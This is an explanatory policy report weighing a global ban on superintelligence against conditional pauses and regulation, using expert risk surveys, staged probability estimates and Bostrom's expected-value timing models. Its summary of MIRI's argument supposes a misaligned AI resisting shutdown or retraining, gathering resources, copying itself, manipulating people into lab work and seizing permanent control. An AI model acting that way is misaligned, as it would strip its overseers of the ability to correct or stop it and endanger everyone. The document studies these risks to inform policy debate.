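# Is a Ban on Superintelligence Justified if the Risk of Catastrophe Is 10 to 30 Percent?

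## What a ban on superintelligence is, and what the case for it assumes

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit developing artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most proposed bans would apply worldwide. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and some scientists and campaigners want governments to stop them. The best-known argument for a ban is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Many researchers who take the danger seriously put the chance far lower, often between a few percent and a third. If they are right, the argument's main premise is false and a ban needs a different defence.

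In this report, a moderate risk means a 10 to 30 percent chance that building superintelligence on the present course leads to catastrophe, defined as either human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

### Misalignment and the thesis that everyone dies

The danger behind the argument is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. This could happen because engineers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, but nobody can inspect the weights and tell how the model would act in circumstances unlike its training.

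In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue from this opacity that building superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. They write that if any company or group "anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they insist that this is not hyperbole. They still think there is hope, because governments can prevent the technology from being built.

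MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case step by step. A system that can finish long and difficult tasks has to keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles come up, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. Training selects for that persistence, but it does not reliably select for the outcome the developers had in mind. Natural selection similarly favoured humans who fed themselves well, but it did so by giving them a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving that purpose once people invented junk food. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal, because either would leave its original goal unmet. It would also have reason to gather resources, which help with nearly any goal and which humans need to stay alive.

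The final step is that developers may not be able to learn from failures the way engineers normally do. Tests on a model too weak to take over cannot show how it would behave once it could, and the first failure of a strong enough system might leave no survivors. On these premises, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

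Moderate estimates come from doubting some of these steps without dismissing them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, asked how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen in the years before one existed. He pointed out that AI developers can stop the process, check the results and make changes, whereas evolution had no engineer to do this. Tighter security at laboratories might block a system's attempt to copy itself or start a pandemic. Visible harms along the way might push governments to act.

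To take invented figures, someone with such doubts might give a 50 percent chance that developers fail to align the first superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that nobody then notices and stops it in time, and a 60 percent chance that it goes on to defeat human resistance. Multiplied, these give 18 percent. So a reader can think the book overconfident at every stage and still reach a risk that few people would accept on a flight. Kraus himself wrote that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

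People who work on AI safety also disagree more about extinction than about takeover, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another critical review of the book. This is one reason to count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if humans survive it.

### What the proposed bans would stop, and until when

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty that would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could result in superintelligence. Their argument applies no matter who builds it, so a halt by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. MIRI would keep the ban at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, and thinks the research needed to reach that point might well take several generations of scientists.

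The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It has drawn far more supporters and now has 71,390 signatures. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until most scientists agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

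Neither condition specifies a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 95 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can both sign. The word "safely" also leaves open how far the risk would have to fall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he wants the risk to be "very low", though not zero. He reads the statement as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, so ordinary AI development would continue. An open letter that the institute organised in March 2023 was broader, because it covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but weaker, because it asked only for a pause in training of at least six months.

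People disagree about whether the Statement amounts to a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the word, as did the institute's own newsletter. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook and signed the Statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell has a point about the purpose. But development would be illegal from the start and stay illegal until somebody met the conditions, and most people would call that a ban, even though it could be lifted.

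The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition for lifting the ban. He could not see how existing research would proceed in practice under an "until proven safe" rule. The one-sentence call for a ban does not answer his objection, because it does not say which research counts as developing superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from researchers at MIRI for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The treaty would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques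 on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty (May 2026) keeps the same numbers.

These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but nobody could train a general-purpose model of even R1's size.

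The draft treaty sets a low ceiling on training because it defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, and nobody knows how much training would produce it. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

Limits on computation alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it with no oversight. So the treaty would also prohibit research that makes frontier training more efficient, a step its designers call "controversial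 and normally a bad idea". This prohibition bears most directly on Ball's worry, which the designers more or less concede, saying only that they hope the restrictions can stay narrow outside AI.

To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Members could impose sanctions on violators, including states that never joined, and as a last resort could sabotage their AI hardware or attack it militarily. Whether governments would sign or obey such a treaty is a separate question.

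The agreement would have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might need to last for decades. They suggest several tests for lifting it: a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems, a settled consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to build the system. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course creates more.

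### Why "only" 10 percent changes the argument

Scher and colleagues ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent. They answer that this risk is unacceptable, and that societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

That answer is a persuasive reason to do something, but to support a ban, one must also believe that milder policies would leave too much of the risk in place. Scher and colleagues believe this because they think nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so licensors and auditors would have nothing reliable to check. But someone who puts the risk at 10 percent usually thinks that developers have a fair chance of solving alignment, or of catching failures in time, and will be less inclined to accept this argument. Scher and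 colleagues write for readers with moderate estimates, but at this step they rely on a view of the problem that tends to go with high ones.

There are also reasons for a ban besides misalignment. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce the danger of war between states, mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by terrorists, and note that people who do not fear misalignment may favour a halt for those reasons. The Statement's second condition, public buy-in, concerns consent more than safety, and a perfectly safe superintelligence could fail it. A full case for or against a ban would have to weigh all of this. On the narrower question of what the risk of misalignment can justify when the chance of catastrophe is moderate, a ban has two main rivals.

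A ban is a prohibition on developing superintelligence that applies now and lasts either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. The Statement and the MIRI treaty are both bans in this sense.

Under a conditional pause, development continues but must stop if a trigger agreed in advance is reached, such as a model passing a test of its ability to automate AI research. Its appeal is that nobody gives up the benefits of development before there is a sign of danger. Scher and colleagues reply that no method reliably predicts when dangerous abilities will appear, so a trigger may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection.

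Regulated development lets the work go on under licences, audits and required evidence of safety at each step. Existing law requires much less. California's Senate Bill 53, which the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* describes as the first of its kind in the United States, makes AI companies disclose their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report serious incidents. It does not require anyone to show that a model is safe before building it. Proposals can also mix the types, as the treaty does with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and a licensing scheme just below.

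The size of the risk does not determine which of these to choose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if companies carry on as they are, and governments must choose between a ten-year ban and regulation that causes no delay. Suppose also that people would accept 4 extra percentage points of risk to avoid waiting ten years for the benefits of superintelligence. If researchers use the decade well, the ban might reduce the risk to 5 percent, while regulation reduces it to 14. Adding 4 points for the delay brings the ban's total to 9, which is clearly better than 14.

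If alignment researchers make little headway without advanced systems to study, and the ban therefore lowers the risk only to 17 percent, its total with the 4 points for delay is 21. That is worse than regulation's 14 and slightly worse than the 20 for doing nothing. If the decade is productive but people mind the wait more, at 10 points instead of 4, the ban's total is 15 and it narrowly loses to regulation. All these cases assume a 20 percent risk without any policy. If that risk were 95 percent, as the book's thesis implies, and the ban still cut it to 5 while regulation cut it only to 80, a delay worth 4 or 10 points would hardly matter.

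## How likely experts think catastrophe is

Superintelligence has never existed, so estimates of its danger rely on judgement rather than counts of past accidents. The range of 10 to 30 percent comes partly from public statements by prominent people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of advanced AI, lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25, and Elon Musk at 10 to 30. It lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, so knowing how the technology works evidently does not settle the question.

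The range also comes from surveys, which reach researchers who have never made a public statement on the subject.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on those results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

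The main question in both years was how likely future AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents answered a version with a time limit or one that named a particular cause.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI (1,321 answers) | 5% | 16.2% |
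| October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| October 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 10% | 18.3% |
| December 2024 | All three versions pooled (1,489 answers) | 10% | 18.2% |

In the pooled answers from 2024, 51 percent of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. A risk of 10 to 30 percent is therefore in the upper middle of their estimates, and nearly half of them gave a lower figure.

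The 2023 results are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on another topic in the 2024 survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

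The sample has weaknesses too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey and linked it to effective altruism, a movement whose critics think it neglects the harms AI does today. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods.

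Surveys of other groups have produced very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard University that used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band and the mean was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so it was not a random sample, and the organisers had added a condition that development would continue "unimpeded". The poll doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

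In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought too little is known to give a number.

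The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, compares AI experts with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The central 90 percent of nonzero estimates from experts and superforecasters ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

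Some similar figures also count less severe catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the harm AI would do over five years, both with and without assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to limit it. They gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single very bad cyberattack could cost that much and still leave humanity in full control of its future.

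When researchers in a British survey were asked an open question about what concerned them most about AI, only 3 percent named the threat to human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent. These findings are compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about harms they expect to see soon.

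The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the work.

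### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The researchers' median answer in December 2024 was 10 percent, and the mean was 18 percent. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more.

For example, ten invented answers with the same shape might be 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 40 and 70 percent. Their median is 10 percent and their mean is 18.2 percent. If the highest answer were 30 instead of 70, the mean would fall to 14.2 percent and the median would stay the same. High answers raise the mean much more than low ones reduce it because an answer can be up to 90 points above 10 percent but only 10 points below it.

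The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the better guide for a reader who thinks any respondent might be right and cannot tell which, because it gives each answer equal weight. However, a few careless answers of 100 can distort the mean more than the median. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled while the mean rose by only two points, which suggests that researchers in the middle of the field became more worried and that the number of very worried researchers stayed about the same. Part of the median's rise may also be due to rounding, since people tend to answer 5 or 10 and rarely 7.

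### What each estimate assumes

The AI Impacts question sets no conditions, so each respondent has to judge whether anyone will build superintelligence, how far ahead to look, and whether governments will intervene, and then combine those judgments into one number.

Suppose a researcher believes that building superintelligence on the present course would carry a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a two in three chance that it becomes technically possible by 2050, and an even chance that governments would then stop it or make it safe. Suppose also that the risk is zero if the technology never arrives or governments act in time. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is then 20 percent (30 × 2/3) if governments do nothing, and 10 percent if she allows for the chance that they act. She could give 30, 20 or 10 percent without contradicting herself, depending on what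 the question assumes.

The 30 percent figure is the relevant one for judging a ban. The 10 percent figure already includes the chance that governments intervene, possibly with a ban, so using it to argue that a ban is unnecessary would be circular. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argued similarly that some optimistic forecasters must be expecting governments to ban or curb the technology. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects to the reasoning "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low", where P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe from AI.

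The gap between the overall risk and the risk if such systems are built depends on how likely someone is to build them. If a researcher thinks this is 80 percent likely and expects no policy response, an overall risk of 10 percent implies a risk of 12.5 percent if they are built, which is a small correction. The expected policy response could change the number much more, but surveys seldom ask about it.

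Some forecasting surveys ask for predictions that assume a particular pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When the question didn't specify a pace, the median expert expected little change.

Individual researchers' 2026 estimates have the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss but gives no time frame, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.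 Hubinger may think the danger continues after the decade his number covers, so his view could be closer to Irving's than the figures suggest.

### Estimates built from steps

Some people break the probability of catastrophe into parts rather than guess the total. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways that humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed.

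If each of the four safeguards has a 40 percent chance of working, the risk is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. One of the four is a ban, so someone deciding whether to have a ban should leave it out, which raises the risk to about 22 percent. Leaving out the scientific barriers too gives a 36 percent risk once somebody has built the system.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these survival stories. If all four safeguards were equally good, getting the risk down to 1 percent would take almost 70 percent confidence in each. That is high for the ban, since they expect a race between developers to make one very hard to maintain. But an optimist could be 99 percent sure that AI systems will have harmless goals and still doubt the other three safeguards, and anyone who disagrees would have to argue about alignment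 itself. Cappelen and colleagues also look a few thousand years ahead and count a severe loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so their framework should give higher risk estimates than a question about the next few decades.

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and arrived at 2.6 percent. Harms, who wrote a long reply, confirmed with him what each step meant:

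- There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI that could seize power.
- If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes such systems safe enough.
- If ordinary training fails, there is a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods work.
- If those fail too, there is a 60 percent chance that people notice dangerous behaviour, shut the systems down and ban them worldwide until alignment is solved.
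- If nobody stops them, there is a 20 percent chance that the systems still cannot defeat humanity.

Catastrophe requires all five to go badly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or about 2.6 percent. The blogger did not find this reassuring, because he thinks people are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

The result is sensitive to his two 70 percent figures. If both were 30 percent, the total would be 14 percent. His estimate also relies on a ban, which is part of the fourth step and, as Harms notes, is allowed for in the first. Without those two steps, the blogger's numbers give a 7 percent chance of catastrophe once somebody builds superintelligence and nobody stops it.

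Harms mainly objects to the method, which Yudkowsky has called the "multiple stage fallacy". People tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely. The same method can also make an event look likely. Harms imagines someone who splits survival into a hundred separate years and gives each a modest-sounding 99 percent chance of survival, which results in a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

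The blogger anticipated this objection. He answered that each of his figures already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a long story without multiplying the chances of its parts. Both points are right, but it is hard to account fully for the earlier failures. Someone might think it equally likely that alignment is very hard, so that each of three safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing, or fairly easy, so that each has a 10 percent chance. The average chance of failure is 50 percent for each safeguard, and multiplying three of those gives a 12.5 percent chance that all three fail. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent. Once the first safeguard has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the estimate for the second should rise from 50 to 82 percent.

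This is a reason to doubt the blogger's third step. If ordinary training failed to make powerful systems safe, that would be evidence that the problem is deep, and 70 percent confidence in the next method seems generous. However, the objection does not establish the right figure, and Harms offers no calculation of his own to replace the 2.6 percent.

Harms also argues that the list leaves out other routes to disaster. People might use an obedient superintelligence for mass murder, one rogue system might do enough damage even if most were safe, or humans might gradually lose control to AI systems that outcompete them. The blogger had put the chance of catastrophe by other means, such as misuse, at about 8 percent. Adding the 2.6 percent brings his total to a little over 10 percent, the bottom of the moderate range, though he calls himself an optimist.

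In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes a shorter calculation. He asks for the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI (A), that someone would deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic (B), that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences would protect us anyway (D). All four assume no relevant change in regulation. The risk is then A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D). If A is 80 percent and the others are 50 percent each, which are illustrative numbers and not Bengio's own estimates, the risk is 30 percent. The choice of causes matters, since leaving out deliberate misuse (B) lowers the risk to 20 percent. Bengio advises people who are unsure of the four numbers to average the final product over the values they think possible, which avoids the error of multiplying averages.

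### Whether these numbers can guide policy

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Critics think this uncertainty undermines his estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that evidence must be able to disprove a scientific claim, and that a claim that fails this test resembles religious argument. Hanania writes that a layperson can usually trust an expert consensus, but that experts on this question agree on nothing.

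Nobody can check a probability of extinction against a record of past extinctions. This applies to LeCun's 0.01 percent as well as to higher estimates, so it is no reason to prefer a low number. People are also usually willing to act on odds of this kind. Investors, for example, put a price on the chance that a particular company will go bankrupt, even though it can do so only once.

Some of the steps behind an estimate can also be checked against evidence, even if the total can't. In the Scripps article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could make a deadly virus it had designed, because every detail of the assembly has to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Experiments on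 how much current models help with such work would give some evidence about who is right.

Agreement on a figure does not make it reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10 percent to the AI Impacts question, the same as the human researchers' median in 2024. This is weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from text that people wrote, quite possibly including reports of these surveys.

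One commenter on Hanania's article argued that policy does not need a precise number. In this view, a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction should get much the same response, since both are far too high and governments should try to cut either by a few orders of magnitude. This argument, like the similar one from Scher and colleagues, is a better reason to do something than to choose a ban. Suppose again that people would accept 4 extra percentage points of risk to avoid a ten-year delay. If the risk is 2 percent, a ban can remove at most 2 points, so it would not be worth the delay however well researchers use the decade. If the risk is 17 percent, a ban might be well worth it.

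The surveys support the rough judgement that a large share of experts consider the danger far from negligible, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 15 percent risk. An argument for or against a ban is weak if it depends on a difference that small.

### Two ways to believe 20 percent

Two people can agree that the risk is 20 percent and mean different things. One thinks that developers understand the problem moderately well, that their methods will probably work, and that any attempt to build superintelligence would have about a one in five chance of going wrong. The other thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and the risk is 95 percent, and an 80 percent chance that the risk is only 1 percent, which averages to about 20 percent.

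A single survey answer cannot distinguish the two views. The spread of answers across a group is informative, though it doesn't show what any one member believes. If five researchers all hold the first view, the median and mean are both 20 percent. If one of the five is sure of 95 percent and the other four are sure of 1 percent, the mean is still about 20 percent but the median is 1 percent. The AI Impacts results lie between these cases, with answers scattered from zero to 100 percent and no sharp split into two groups. A reader who gives each respondent equal weight ends up closer to the second person's view, because much of the average risk comes from the minority with very high estimates.

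If researchers learned how hard alignment is, the first person's estimate might move by a few points, while the second person's would move to near 95 percent or near 1 percent. This difference affects how much a delay spent on research is worth.

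## Expected-value models that count only people alive today

The value of a delay depends on how far the risk falls and on what people lose while they wait. An expected-value model can compare the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures value in years of life and counts only people alive today. Models that also count later generations can give very different answers.

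Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A patient might accept a high chance of dying in surgery or might wait for a better surgeon, but the disease gets more dangerous in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century.

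Bostrom's models count only deaths as catastrophe. If a misaligned superintelligence took permanent control but let people live long lives, that would count as a success in the models. He points this out and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never build it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

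If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people 1,400 more years of life, they can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is better than the 40 years they can expect without it as long as x is below the break-even risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 percent.

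A risk of 10 to 30 percent is below the break-even risk in all these cases, so a permanent ban would shorten the average life. But most proposed bans would end once certain conditions were met, so the relevant question for those bans is whether to launch now or later.

### When waiting pays

In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, someone who dies during a one-year delay loses an 80 percent chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,120 expected years. The average loss per person is 2.5 percent of that, or 28 years. The delay also gives people one more year of ordinary life before they face the danger, so the net loss is 27 years.

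Each percentage point removed from the risk is worth 1 percent of 1,400 years, or 14 years. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety research during the year reduces the risk by more than 27/14, or about 1.9, percentage points.

In general, waiting pays as long as the yearly fall in risk is greater than

m₀(1 − P) − m₁

where P is the current risk, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful one (1/1,400). The required fall is about 2.2 points at a risk of 10 percent and 1.7 points at 30 percent. It gets smaller as the risk rises because people who die waiting have missed a less promising gamble.

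Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Progress of 10 percent a year, for example, would take a 20 percent risk down to 18 percent in the first year and 16.2 percent in the second. If g is that proportion and r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where P₀ is the risk at the start. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. In the table below, the middle column is Bostrom's. The other two apply his formula to risks that he did not include.

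| Proportional fall in risk each year | Best wait at 10% risk | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

A reader who commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recoded the model and reproduced Bostrom's figures, except for one misprint at a risk of 95 percent.

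The waits are short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. For any wait to be worthwhile, progress must exceed about 20 percent a year if the risk starts at 10 percent, 9 percent if it starts at 20 percent, and 5 percent if it starts at 30 percent.

A short wait can end with a high risk or a low one. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 18.6 percent. With 50 percent progress, it is when the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. Someone who knows only that the best delay is "modest" therefore can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

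Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. The assumption that risk falls at a constant proportional rate also poorly fits someone whose 20 percent estimate averages two possibilities, near-certain catastrophe and near-certain safety, because research could move that estimate sharply up or down.

### Discounting and diminishing returns

In the simplest model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a year of life ten years from now is worth about three quarters of one today.

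Discounting future years greatly reduces the gain from superintelligence. At 3 percent a year, the 40 years that people now expect to live are worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 years they could expect if superintelligence goes well are worth only about 33. By Bostrom's formulas, the break-even risk of catastrophe then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. At 5 percent a year, it is 32 percent, barely above the 10 to 30 percent range.

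The best wait before launch changes less. At 20 percent risk and 10 percent annual progress, it rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years with a 3 percent discount rate and to 3.8 years with a 5 percent rate. If annual progress is 50 percent, it stays at about 2.6 years. At 10 percent risk and 10 percent annual progress, launching immediately is still best.

Bostrom then assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as it is now, which favors launching earlier. With a 3 percent discount rate, 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, it is again best to launch at once. Making the future a thousand times better than the present would change little more, because the present already counts for almost nothing in comparison and the best launch date depends on the chance of reaching that future.

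People also may not value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year life. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. So he uses a standard formula in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. He sets the parameter for how fast the value declines to 0.26, a typical figure from health economics studies.

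With this change, and keeping the 3 percent discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the best wait at 20 percent risk is 1.1 years if progress is 10 percent a year, and the risk at launch is 17.9 percent. If progress is 50 percent a year, the best wait is 2.3 years and the risk at launch is 4.1 percent.

A parameter of 0.26 describes someone only mildly cautious, who would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Readers who would refuse that bet can expect their break-even risk to be lower than Bostrom's.

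As Bostrom summarises it, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. The planner tolerates a much greater total risk if the AI also reduces death rates.

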